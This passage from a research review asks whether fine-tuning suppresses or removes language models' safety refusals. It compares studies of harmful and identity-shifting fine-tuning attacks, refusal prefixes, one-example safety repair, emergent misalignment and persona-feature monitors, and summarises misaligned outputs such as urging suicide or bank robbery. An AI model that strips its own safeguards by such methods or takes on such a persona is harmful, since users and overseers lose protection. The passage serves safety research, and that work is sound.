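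Results were similar for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. With the prefix, the harmfully trained versions still gave harmful responses to 87% and 93% of requests, respectively. The rates were 14% and 17% after identity-shifting training, and 14% and 23% after ordinary training. Kazdan and colleagues also let the aligned model write the first 15 tokens of each answer, which is more realistic because nobody has to know in advance which requests are harmful. With this method, Llama-3's ASR was 72% after harmful training and about 14% after either identity-shifting or ordinary training.

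The harmfully trained model had the highest ASR before the prefix was added, so more of the same damage could explain part of the difference. The identity-shifted models are evidence against this, because they had a higher ASR than the ordinarily trained models in all three model families but were no more harmful than them once the prefix was added. A better comparison would use a harmfully trained model whose training was stopped at an ASR of about 70%. The ordinary data also may not have been entirely benign, since OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 10% of it.

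These results fit the hypothesis for harmful data but not for adversarial data as a whole, because the identity-shifted models responded to the prefix at least as well as those trained on ordinary data. As in several of the internal measurements, the outcome seems to depend on whether the training data contains harmful answers.

If harmful training only undid safety training, the result would resemble a base model, and a refusal prefix should still work. But the rates of harmful answers with the prefix were 78% to 93% after harmful training, far above the 1% to 16% in Qi and colleagues' base models, so the training probably did more than return the model to its earlier state. It seems to have taught the model to give harmful answers even after the opening words of a refusal.

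A refusal prefix that fails to stop a fine-tuned model from complying does not prove that training removed the refusal mechanism. A strong new habit of complying could override a mechanism that is otherwise intact, and Lee and colleagues' patching experiments suggest that part of it survives harmful training in Llama-3.1. A failed prefix is better evidence of how far compliance extends into the response than of what happened to the original refusal behaviour.

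### A conflicting result for identity-shifted models

Leong and colleagues got a very different result for identity-shifting training when they tested whether their two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat could complete a refusal. They had the aligned model write five refusals for each harmful request, cut these off at various lengths, and made the fine-tuned models continue them. Llama Guard 2 judged the responses. Their measure is a ratio:

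normalised unsafe rate = (unsafe responses with the prefix) / (unsafe responses without it)

The ratio stayed at about 0.5 even with prefixes of up to 50 tokens. The identity-shifted model generally did worse than the harmfully trained one. In Kazdan and colleagues' experiment, the same ratio for identity-shifted Llama-3 would be only about 0.07.

The training data may explain some of this. Kazdan and colleagues' 5,000 identity-shifting answers all begin with the same declaration of obedience, so the model could learn to comply after that declaration and change little else. A refusal prefix replaces that declaration. Leong and colleagues' much smaller training run gave the model less opportunity to learn such a specific pattern. This explanation is untested, and the two studies also used different models, prefixes and judges.

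The table gives the share of harmful answers that remained after the prefix was added, calculated from each study's rates to make the studies easier to compare.

| Model | Training | Prefix | What the judge counted | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base (Qi and colleagues) | none | "I apologize" | highest harm grade only | 21% |
| Llama-2-7B base (Qi and colleagues) | none | "I apologize, but I cannot" | highest harm grade only | 3% |
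| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 extra refusals (Guo and colleagues) | ordinary | "I'm sorry" | any unsafe response | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, about 10,000 extra refusals (Guo and colleagues) | ordinary | "I'm sorry" | any unsafe response | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B (Kazdan and colleagues) | ordinary | "I'm sorry I cannot" | any harmful response | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B (Kazdan and colleagues) | identity-shifting | "I'm sorry I cannot" | any harmful response | 7% |
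| Llama-3-8B (Kazdan and colleagues) | harmful | "I'm sorry I cannot" | any harmful response | 81% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Leong and colleagues) | harmful or identity-shifting | up to 50 tokens of a real refusal | any unsafe response | about 50% |

Differences between studies are hard to interpret unless they are very large. A forced refusal probably produces many mixed responses, which decline and then give some harmful detail. Qi and colleagues' judge would not count most of these as unsafe, whereas Llama Guard could. So the gap between the base model's 3% to 21% and Leong and colleagues' 50% may partly reflect the judges. The prefix matters too, since three extra words changed the same base model's rate sevenfold.

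Comparisons within a study avoid these problems, so Kazdan and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence here, but they did not include a base model. Testing the base version of Llama-3-8B with the same prefix and judge would show whether the 7.6% after ordinary training is better than the result for a model with no safety training.

### Safety prompts

The main evidence that safety prompts work after benign training comes from *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (February 2024). Lyu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary data with and without the safety prompt that Meta recommended for Llama-2, and then tested them with and without it. They used DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models do especially badly. OpenOrca, shown in the table, is a general instruction dataset.

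| Model and training data | ASR, no safety prompt | Safety prompt at test only | Safety prompt in training and at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 11.00% | 1.08% | 18.08% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, OpenOrca | 36.25% | 2.50% | 21.50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 22.75% | 4.50% | 27.00% |

For Llama-2, the safety prompt reversed nearly all the erosion as long as the model hadn't seen it during fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned on GSM8K kept most of its gains in maths, scoring 30.0% with the safety prompt and 33.4% without, compared with 20.3% before fine-tuning. The prompt also helped when the harmful requests looked like the training data. On 100 requests that began like a GSM8K problem and ended with something harmful, it cut the attack success rate from 22% to 5%.

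The GPT-3.5 figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they look. Before any fine-tuning, the model's attack success rate was already 27.25% without the safety prompt and 0.75% with it. Fine-tuning hadn't raised the rate without the prompt, so there was no erosion for the prompt to reverse, and it had raised the rate with the prompt.

The right-hand column suggests that benign fine-tuning ties compliance to the format of the training examples. A model that learns to solve maths problems under a safety prompt also learns to answer under that prompt, which then becomes much less effective. This fits suppression, because the model still refuses when the format changes. But a safety prompt, like a refusal prefix, tells the model what to do, so a model might obey it through general instruction-following even if none of its safety training remained. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work that used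 prompts to get harmless answers from language models before chat models were common.

Leong and colleagues added Llama-2's safety prompt to the refusal prefixes on their harmfully trained and identity-shifted models, but the prompt helped only a little. They had trained both models under other system prompts, so the safety prompt was new to the models, as it was when it worked so well after benign training. The prompt's effect therefore differed between benign and adversarial training of the same aligned model. However, this comparison is confounded by how far safety had eroded, because Leong and colleagues' models complied with most harmful requests, whereas ASR in the benign Llama-2 models above was between 11% and 36%.

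In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) later tested whether models could recover partway through a harmful answer. They fine-tuned models with LoRA on either Alpaca or harmful data, and gave them the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They then inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and applied a simple classifier to the model's internal state at that point. After 1,000 steps on Alpaca, the classifier still flagged more than 99% of the harmful answers from Gemma-2-9B. After harmful training, it flagged about 90% for Gemma-2 and nearly 100% for Llama-2.

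The internal signs of harm were still readable after both kinds of training. That doesn't mean the models would have refused, because the classifier, not the model, stops the answer. As with the earlier probes, this result is also weak evidence about whether safety training survived.

Another result from the same experiment is less favourable to the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a Gemma-2 model whose safety training had taught it to break off harmful answers. With 100 harmful tokens already in its answer, the model refused about 90% of the time before fine-tuning, but only about 10% after 50 steps on Alpaca. This kind of deeper safety training had kept Llama-2's ASR low after benign fine-tuning, but in that test the model wrote its own opening. The Gemma-2 result suggests that benign training can also weaken refusals well beyond the first few tokens.

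## How much retraining restores safety in each case?

Prompts and refusal prefixes don't change a fine-tuned model's weights, so they can only bring out behavior the model still has. Retraining the model on a few refusals tests how close it is to refusing again. Restoring refusals should take few safety examples or training steps if fine-tuning suppressed the behavior, and many if it removed it. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a model needs more retraining after adversarial fine-tuning than after benign fine-tuning.

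The most direct evidence goes against that prediction. But for a behavior as simple as refusal, it's doubtful that the amount of retraining needed to restore it shows whether fine-tuning suppressed or removed it.

### What fast relearning can show

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) called this test reverse fine-tuning in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one experiment, they trained small models to write children's stories with plot twists, then trained them to leave the twists out. They then retrained these models on twists, alongside a control model whose original training included no twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist, for the method that suppressed twists most completely.

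| Model | At the start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models behaved the same at the start and nearly the same at the end, but the two that had once written twists changed faster in between, which shows that they had kept something of that behavior. Every figure here is roughly a multiple of one sixteenth, so the samples were probably tiny, but the training loss also fell much faster in those two models.

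The last row shows how fast a model learns when it starts without the earlier training. Without that baseline, a rise from 12% to 56% in 30 steps would look fast, but we couldn't compare it with learning for the first time. Most safety studies don't include this comparison.

The models also had to relearn different things in the two cases. The ability to produce twists came from the original training, and fine-tuning had covered it up. Refusals are more like the small change that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing ability. Jain and colleagues call such a change a "wrapper" and suggest that safety training may produce one. In a separate task, where models counted symbols in a string, pruning 5 to 15 neurons was enough to undo a wrapper. If refusals depend on something that small, further training could delete it completely and the model could still relearn it in a few steps, because there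 is so little to learn.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used a control that doesn't require a second model. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. After they retrained the model on half of the old questions, accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. Even after the model had finished learning about the new people, this retraining brought accuracy back to 96%. The model couldn't have learned one person's birthday from another's, so it must have kept the facts.

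This control doesn't work for refusals, because refusing is a single behavior that carries over from one harmful request to the next. A model with no trace of its safety training could learn to refuse from half a list of harmful requests and then refuse the other half.

### One refusal repairs every kind of damage

In *Safety at One Shot* (January 2026), Zhang and colleagues applied the same repair procedure to models damaged by benign fine-tuning and by adversarial fine-tuning. They trained each model for ten passes on a single example, a request for ways round a system's security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. They used an optimisation method to choose this example from 256 candidates, so that the repaired model would respond to harmful requests as the aligned model did and still do its new task as the fine-tuned model did.

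The table gives ASR after fine-tuning and after the repair. The figures in the top row are for the aligned models before any fine-tuning.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B (1.5%) | Mistral-7B (23.6%) | Qwen2.5-7B (12.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 17.0% | 100.0% → 10.6% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 84.5% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 15.5% | 90.3% → 9.7% |
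| SAMSum | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
| SQL Create Context | 18.5% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |
| GSM8K | 7.6% → 0.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 14.5% → 9.1% |

The top three rows were no harder to repair than the bottom three, contrary to the hypothesis. Safety after retraining depended on the model and hardly at all on what had eroded its safety. The test has 330 requests, so the gaps of one to three points within a column amount to ten responses at most. Zheng and colleagues had already seen something similar in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten identity-shifting dialogues cut its safety on AdvBench from 100% to 0%, and retraining on ten refusals written by the original model brought it back to about 99%.

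However, one example is the smallest number anyone can use, so this measure can't show whether one model needs less retraining than another if one example restores both. Suppose a model needs two training steps to recover from SAMSum and eight to recover from harmful data. A ten-step repair on one example would restore both, and both would be recorded as needing "one example". Zhang and colleagues tracked the repair pass by pass for Llama-2 models trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples, and all of them recovered within ten passes, as did larger versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They did not track recovery this way after benign training. The experiment rules out that refusals take hundreds of times more retraining to restore after harmful training, but it could not detect a fourfold difference.

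Some of the harmful datasets were designed to make repair harder. One included the question from the repair example, paired with a harmful answer, but repair still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama from 95.8% to 0.0%. Another taught the model to open with a refusal and then comply. Repair reduced ASR for this attack from 96.4% to zero on Llama, so it can affect more than the opening words, although the two-sentence repair example may simply have taught the model to stop early. On Mistral, the same attack left ASR at 19.2% after repair, and a version with misleading text at the end of each harmful answer left it at 22.8%. These Mistral results are the only signs in the experiment, and slight ones, that more elaborate attacks take more retraining to undo.

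### Ten or fifty refusals after benign training

Guo and colleagues tested safety retraining only on models that had undergone benign fine-tuning. Retraining on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. They take this quick recovery as further evidence that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's representations of safety intact.

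Guo and colleagues trained on ten examples in batches of eight for five passes. That made ten training steps, the same number as training on one example ten times. They don't present ten examples as the minimum. The numbers therefore don't show that benign damage takes ten times as much retraining to repair as harmful damage.

The repair after 5,000 examples raises a bigger problem for their conclusion. Full fine-tuning on that much Alpaca data had ruined the safer Llama versions in other ways. Their scores on the MMLU exam had fallen from 63–66% to 28–31%, little better than guessing, and after the repair they were still only 28–33%. Perhaps the training wrecked most of what the exam measures and spared the structure behind refusals, but Guo and colleagues argue that safety is *more* fragile than knowledge. It seems likelier that refusing is so easy to learn that even a badly damaged model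 can pick it up from 50 examples. (Some of the fall in MMLU could itself be a failure to apply knowledge that the model still has, as in the experiment with invented people.)

In models fine-tuned with LoRA, the repair changed scores on three general tests by about two points at most. After full fine-tuning, the versions with about 10,000 extra refusals lost more on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Llama's score fell by 10.6 points and Qwen's by 13.0.

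### Ten examples compared with what?

A raw count of examples means little until it is set against the cost of learning to refuse in the first place:

relative cost = (examples needed to relearn) / (examples needed to learn the first time)

A value near 0 suggests that most of the structure survived, and one near 1 that the model had to relearn it from scratch. Guo and colleagues' experiment provides numbers for both parts because they had first trained their models to 0% ASR with either 256 or about 10,000 refusals.

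| Benign training | Examples to relearn | Relative to 256 | Relative to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Alpaca examples | 10 | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 Alpaca examples | 50 | 19.5% | 0.5% |

All four values are weaker evidence of suppression than they look. The two columns differ by a factor of about 40 only because Guo and colleagues chose to use more data in one case than in the other, and neither 256 nor 10,000 is the number that the model needed. Counting steps also changes the percentages. The 256 refusals took 65 training steps (13 batches, five passes), so a ten-step repair is 15% of the original training, not 4%.

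The denominator is also wrong for a more basic reason. The models trained on 256 refusals were instruction-tuned models from Meta and Alibaba that already refused more than 90% of the harmful requests, so the training only added to the safety they already had.

The number of refusals the eroded model needs to reach 0% ASR should be divided by the number needed by a control that can follow instructions but has never had safety training, fine-tuned on the same Alpaca examples. If the control needs 200 refusals, the eroded model's 10 give a ratio of 5%, which means almost all of the safety training survived. If the control needs only 12, the ratio is 83%, and almost none of it did. Comparing benign and adversarial training requires this ratio for each, with both models starting at the same ASR.

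The control could well learn to be safe quickly. Lee and colleagues' probes showed that base models already separate harmful from harmless requests nearly as well as aligned ones, and Qi and colleagues showed that base models usually stay safe once a response opens with a firm refusal. The control would only have to learn to open with a refusal when a request is harmful.

### Where repair fails

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group, found re-alignment much harder. They assembled 390 question sets in thirteen categories. Each set has a harmful question from an earlier dataset, a harmful answer generated by ChatGPT and a refusal. They used these sets to train four aligned models (Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) and compared six training methods. Four train the model to imitate the harmful answers (LoRA and three similar methods,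 QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3). The other two, DPO and ORPO, use pairs of answers. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and ORPO does something similar while also training the model to imitate the preferred answer.

They then tried to repair Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 with the same six methods, using 500 pairs sampled from hh-rlhf and 950 from safe-rlhf, both public sets of human preferences. The test had 1,900 unsafe questions, and three language models decided by majority vote whether each response was unsafe.

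Llama-3.1 initially gave unsafe responses to 35% of these questions. In one series of runs, harmful training with ORPO raised this to 74%, and repair with ORPO on hh-rlhf lowered it only to 63%. The repair reversed little more than a quarter of the increase, though it used hundreds of times as many examples as *Safety at One Shot*, which used a single refusal. When both the harmful training and the repair used LoRA or a related method, hh-rlhf lowered the rate by at most 20 points. Repair could also reduce general performance, as when using LoRA and hh-rlhf on a Llama model that IA3 had hardly harmed cut its average score on general tests from 77.5 to 55.8.

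The two sets of results can be partly reconciled, because how much retraining a model needs depends heavily on how directly the repair data teaches refusal. In preference data like hh-rlhf, the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and it may not be a refusal. The larger safe-rlhf sample worked much better. The best repair came from the original 390 questions with the preferences swapped, so that the model learned to prefer plain refusals to harmful answers. Researchers therefore can't use the amount of retraining to measure the damage unless they hold the repair data fixed.

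A comparison of how much retraining each case needs would also need to hold the training method fixed. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, DPO was the best way to repair Llama-3.1 after most kinds of harmful training, but not after harmful training with LoRA or QLoRA, even though the harmful examples were the same. Gemma-2 had resisted harmful training by every method except ORPO, and using LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO to repair the versions that had barely changed made them less safe.

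The study concludes from logit lens results that ORPO overwrote Gemma-2's safeguards instead of suppressing them. On one violent question, the aligned model's later layers favoured words like "sorry", and they still did after LoRA training. After ORPO, the layers from 30 onwards favoured words for the violent act instead. Four of the six repair methods still partly restored the ORPO model's safety. One question is very little evidence, but if the conclusion is right, retraining can partly restore safety even after safeguards have been removed.

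None of these models was fine-tuned on benign data, so the study can't show whether the same preference data would have repaired benign damage more easily. Testing this would be useful, because a repair method that often fails could reveal differences between benign and adversarial damage that don't show up when a single well-chosen refusal is used.

### Does the example uncover refusals or teach them?

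If a repair only uncovered the old refusals, the model should end up about as safe as it was before fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, the repaired models were consistently safer than the original models. Mistral's rate of harmful responses was 23.6% before fine-tuning and between 15.5% and 22.8% after repair, while Qwen's was 12.1% before and between 9.1% and 11.6% after. After harmful training and repair, Mistral's rate was 16.4%, which is about 24 fewer harmful responses to the 330 requests than the original model gave, so at least that part of its safety was new.

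The cause of the rest of the effect is less clear. The repaired models kept their original safety ranking, with Llama safest and Mistral least safe, even after 1,000 harmful examples. This suggests that something particular to each model survived. It could be what remained of the safety training, or a difference from pretraining in how readily each model learns to refuse.

Of the models in these experiments, Mistral comes closest to having no safety training. Its developers say little about safety techniques, and it answered more than half of the unsafe questions in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* before any further training. Yet after harmful training, a single refusal example lowered its ASR by 82 points. If the example only uncovered existing safety, Mistral should have improved less, because it had so little to uncover. Giving the same example to a model with no safety training would show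 how much of the drop is new learning, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include such a model.

The content of the example also mattered. A Llama-2 model trained on harmful data had an ASR of 95.2%. Refusals of vaguely worded requests to cause damage or break the law lowered this to 0.3% or less, while refusals from narrower categories lowered it to between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware). One example from another public dataset brought ASR to 0.0% on both Llama models without mentioning harm. In it, the user asks to hear "something bad" and the model answers that it doesn't understand the question. The original refusals may have been so easy to recover that any small change would restore them. Alternatively, the models may have learned to deflect anything that sounded bad, which the judge would score as safe.

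A test for over-refusal would help to separate these explanations. The repaired models clearly remained useful for ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1 still scored 84.9% on GSM8K, and a Llama-2 model trained on database queries did as well as before in open-ended conversation. These results rule out a model that refuses everything, like the one Wang and colleagues produced by training on refusals of harmless requests. But a model could get the same results and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, because maths problems and database queries don't sound dangerous.

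The repair seems easy to overdo. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that skips training and shifts the weights along the strongest directions of the refusal gradient, which are few under their low-rank explanation. With a shift below 0.8 on their scale, ASR stayed fairly high. Above 1.2, the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task performance fell quickly. Adding more safety examples in ordinary training also reduced task performance, while improving safety only a little.

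If harmless training in a new format, with no refusals in the data, made a fine-tuned model refuse again, the model must have kept the ability to refuse. Zheng and colleagues saw this kind of recovery in a language model's accuracy on financial questions, which fell from 37% to zero after training on science questions, then rose to 62% after training on a different task, with no financial questions in between. More of the *same* training doesn't bring refusals back. The attack success rate against Guo and colleagues' Llama-3.1 was 75.4% after 100 Alpaca examples and 71.2% after 5,000. Nobody seems to have tried restoring refusals by switching to a different harmless task, though it would be easy to compare the results after benign and harmful training.

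A restored safeguard should also be about as hard to break as the original, while a thin new one might break more easily. The closest evidence is in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, where Llama-3.1 went through five rounds of harmful training and repair. With safe-rlhf or the swapped refusals, each repair tended to leave the model slightly less safe than the last, so earlier harmful training had a lasting effect. But each new round of harmful training also did slightly less damage. If harmful training removed safety, that would explain why the model became harder to repair, but not why it became harder to break. It is more likely that the accumulated changes made the model less responsive to both kinds of training. Its general abilities also declined modestly over the same rounds.

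Those repairs used hundreds of examples, and the study measured how unsafe the model was at the end of each round, not how quickly it became unsafe. The single-refusal repair hasn't been tested against a second attack. Counting the harmful examples needed to break the original model and its repaired copies would show whether the repairs restored the model's safety or only its safety score.

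## Does adversarial training change the model's character as well as its refusals?

A refusal rate measures only how a model responds to harmful requests. A fine-tuned model can also misbehave on harmless ones, for instance by suggesting a bank robbery to someone who wants ideas for making money. If adversarial training caused this and benign training didn't, that would be a clear difference between them that attack success rates don't measure.

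Training a model on wrong or harmful answers to ordinary questions does change its character. The evidence is much thinner for harmful and identity-shifting fine-tuning. Training a model to comply with harmful requests often leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged, and nobody seems to have looked inside an identity-shifted model for a change of character.

### Two different failures

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code containing an unmentioned security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) recount in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* that it appeared in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses to open questions and 50% of those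 from the newer GPT-4.1. Many models change far less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of nine open models in which the rate was 0.68% after training on insecure code and 0.07% without it.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests. These models answered far more harmful requests than the insecure-code models, which had turned malicious but still refused most of them. The models trained to comply seldom gave malicious answers to the open questions, so a model can lose its refusals without turning malicious.

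*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, examines an extreme case, a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Its developers had filtered refusals out of its training data and rewarded it for answering every request. On 44 open-ended prompts, it scored 7% for misalignment, defined as malicious intent towards people or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. About half of the misaligned responses recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem, and most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. These faults were confined to a few areas, but after training on wrong advice, the model misbehaved across the whole range of questions, about as much as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training.

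The separation between refusals and character isn't equally clean in every model. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on Betley and colleagues' compliance data, among other datasets. In Mistral-7B, training on either this data or insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers above 6%. Only a small share of the requests in the compliance dataset are harmful, so a purely harmful dataset might change a model's character more.

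Datasets of insecure code and wrong advice pair harmless requests with harmful answers, so they don't fit the usual division into benign and adversarial data. In harmful fine-tuning, the requests are harmful too, and identity-shifting fine-tuning contains no harmful answers. Most research on a model's character has therefore compared the effects of bad and good answers rather than comparing adversarial with benign fine-tuning.

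### How researchers find a persona feature

Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the wrong answers in any field, but not after training on the correct ones. One model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting money when a user needed money fast.

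To find out what had changed inside, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an internal state x into a few parts:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, aᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features but used only 64 for any one token, which makes each feature easier to interpret. They trained it on text similar to GPT-4o's pretraining data, before anyone fine-tuned the model to be bad.

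They then looked for the features that mattered in three steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
2. They steered GPT-4o with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the internal state, x → x + s dᵢ. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of responses coherent.
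3. They steered the misaligned models the other way, with a negative s, to check that this made them behave better.

The strongest of the ten was labeled a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm. Models trained with reinforcement learning to give wrong answers sometimes named a character in their reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

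Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the characters that would give such answers. A rough calculation shows why this could happen quickly. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to its answers coming from a good adviser and 1% to their coming from a malicious one. A good adviser gives a dangerously wrong answer 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50%. After one such answer, the probability of the malicious adviser is about 34%, and after two, about 96%. Gradient training doesn't carry out this calculation, but it favors a similar shift because strengthening one character makes thousands of wrong answers more likely at once.

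This would also explain why the purpose of the request matters. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, the same insecure code had little effect when users asked for it for educational purposes, since a good adviser would also write it in that case. Similarly, training a model to answer harmful requests could be less likely to shift it towards a malicious character, because a character who is merely too obliging would answer them too. Nobody has directly tested this explanation for harmful requests.

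The toxic persona feature could also be used to detect misalignment. Among the advice and code models that Wang and colleagues compared, the rise in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when wrong answers made up 25% of the training data for health advice and 75% for code.

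*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in four open-weight models. Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues also traced the features through a million web documents and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

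Not every misaligned model has a consistent bad character, though. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) gave misaligned models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which one described them. Some chose the misaligned description, as a model with a consistent bad character would. Others gave harmful answers but chose the aligned one.

### Good data repairs the model's character

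Emergent misalignment can be reversed with little training. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained to write insecure code and trained it on correct data for 35 steps, in batches of four. Secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, a single ambiguous response, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps. At the end, the model repaired with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the unrelated data mostly suppressed the spread of misbehaviour and left more of the original insecure coding in place.

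This repair is better evidence of suppression than most of the experiments that restore refusals. A single refusal example may teach a model to refuse, but correct health advice is unlikely to teach it how to answer a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. The model must therefore have kept a well-behaved character to return to. That character could come from pretraining, however, which is full of sensible advice, so the repair doesn't show that the effects of safety training survived.

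Fine-tuning on ordinary, correct data can erode a safe model's refusals, but it restores the original character of a model that has become malicious. This would be hard to explain if refusals and character depended on the same thing. A useful experiment would measure both while fine-tuning a malicious model on ordinary data, since the model could become less malicious and more compliant with harmful requests at the same time.

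### Persona vectors and merely flawed data

In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method that doesn't need an autoencoder. They had a model answer questions under instructions to show a trait, such as evil, and under instructions to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal states in the two cases. Projecting a fine-tuned model's states onto this vector shows whether training has moved the model towards the trait. They tested vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and found that both openly malicious data and merely flawed data, such as maths problems with wrong solutions, could move models along these vectors. An increase along the evil vector is therefore a poor guide to the trainer's intent, because a company could cause one by accident if it fine-tuned on badly checked maths answers.

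Nghiem and colleagues tested an evil persona vector as an alarm during training. They examined 468 saved versions of four models and called a version dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to Betley and colleagues' questions were misaligned. With the settings they chose, the evil vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous versions and raised false alarms for 25.5% of the safe ones. An alternative that combined seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and raised false alarms for 2.0% of the safe ones.

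Some of those false alarms come from harmful data. Many of the safe versions were early stages of runs that later became dangerous, so the evil vector may partly have been detecting the danger early. A different statistical model changed the balance to 8.4% false alarms and 14.7% missed. The test shows that one persona vector can serve as a rough alarm, but it doesn't measure how often that alarm would flag ordinary training as bad.

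In their best comparison of good and bad data, Nghiem and colleagues trained copies of each model on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous answers or sensible ones written by GPT-4o. The dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and the sensible ones to at most 0.46%. But the sensible answers also shifted the models' internal states. In the seven-trait space, this shift was 72% as large as the one from dangerous answers in Llama-3.1-8B and 65% as large in Qwen2.5-7B.

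In Llama and Gemma, training on GSM8K maths problems moved the internal states in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, away from harmlessness and helpfulness and towards power-seeking, but less far. This could mean that benign training is a weaker form of the same process. It seems more likely that the directions for these traits also reflect something common to any fine-tuning, such as a change in style, because nothing in correct maths solutions encourages a model to seek power. In Mistral and Qwen, benign data moved the models less far and in a somewhat different direction.

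### Does ordinary training change character at all?

Long training on ordinary data can shift a model's personality slightly. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and other models on tasks such as GSM8K with six training methods, then gave them questionnaires for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. With standard training, the models' agreement with these traits rose clearly, but only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training data. With less data, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. Scores on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable throughout.

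Personality and resistance to jailbreaks didn't always change together. Inoculation prompting, one of the methods, adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, the model trained with it still had an attack success rate of only 9.3% under jailbreak prompts, but its questionnaire answers drifted as much as those of the model with standard training. A questionnaire is weak evidence about character, however, because a model may agree with more cynical statements and still give good advice.

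*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites another mild effect, in which long fine-tuning on benign instruction data made models less resistant to sycophancy. Neither result looks like emergent misalignment.

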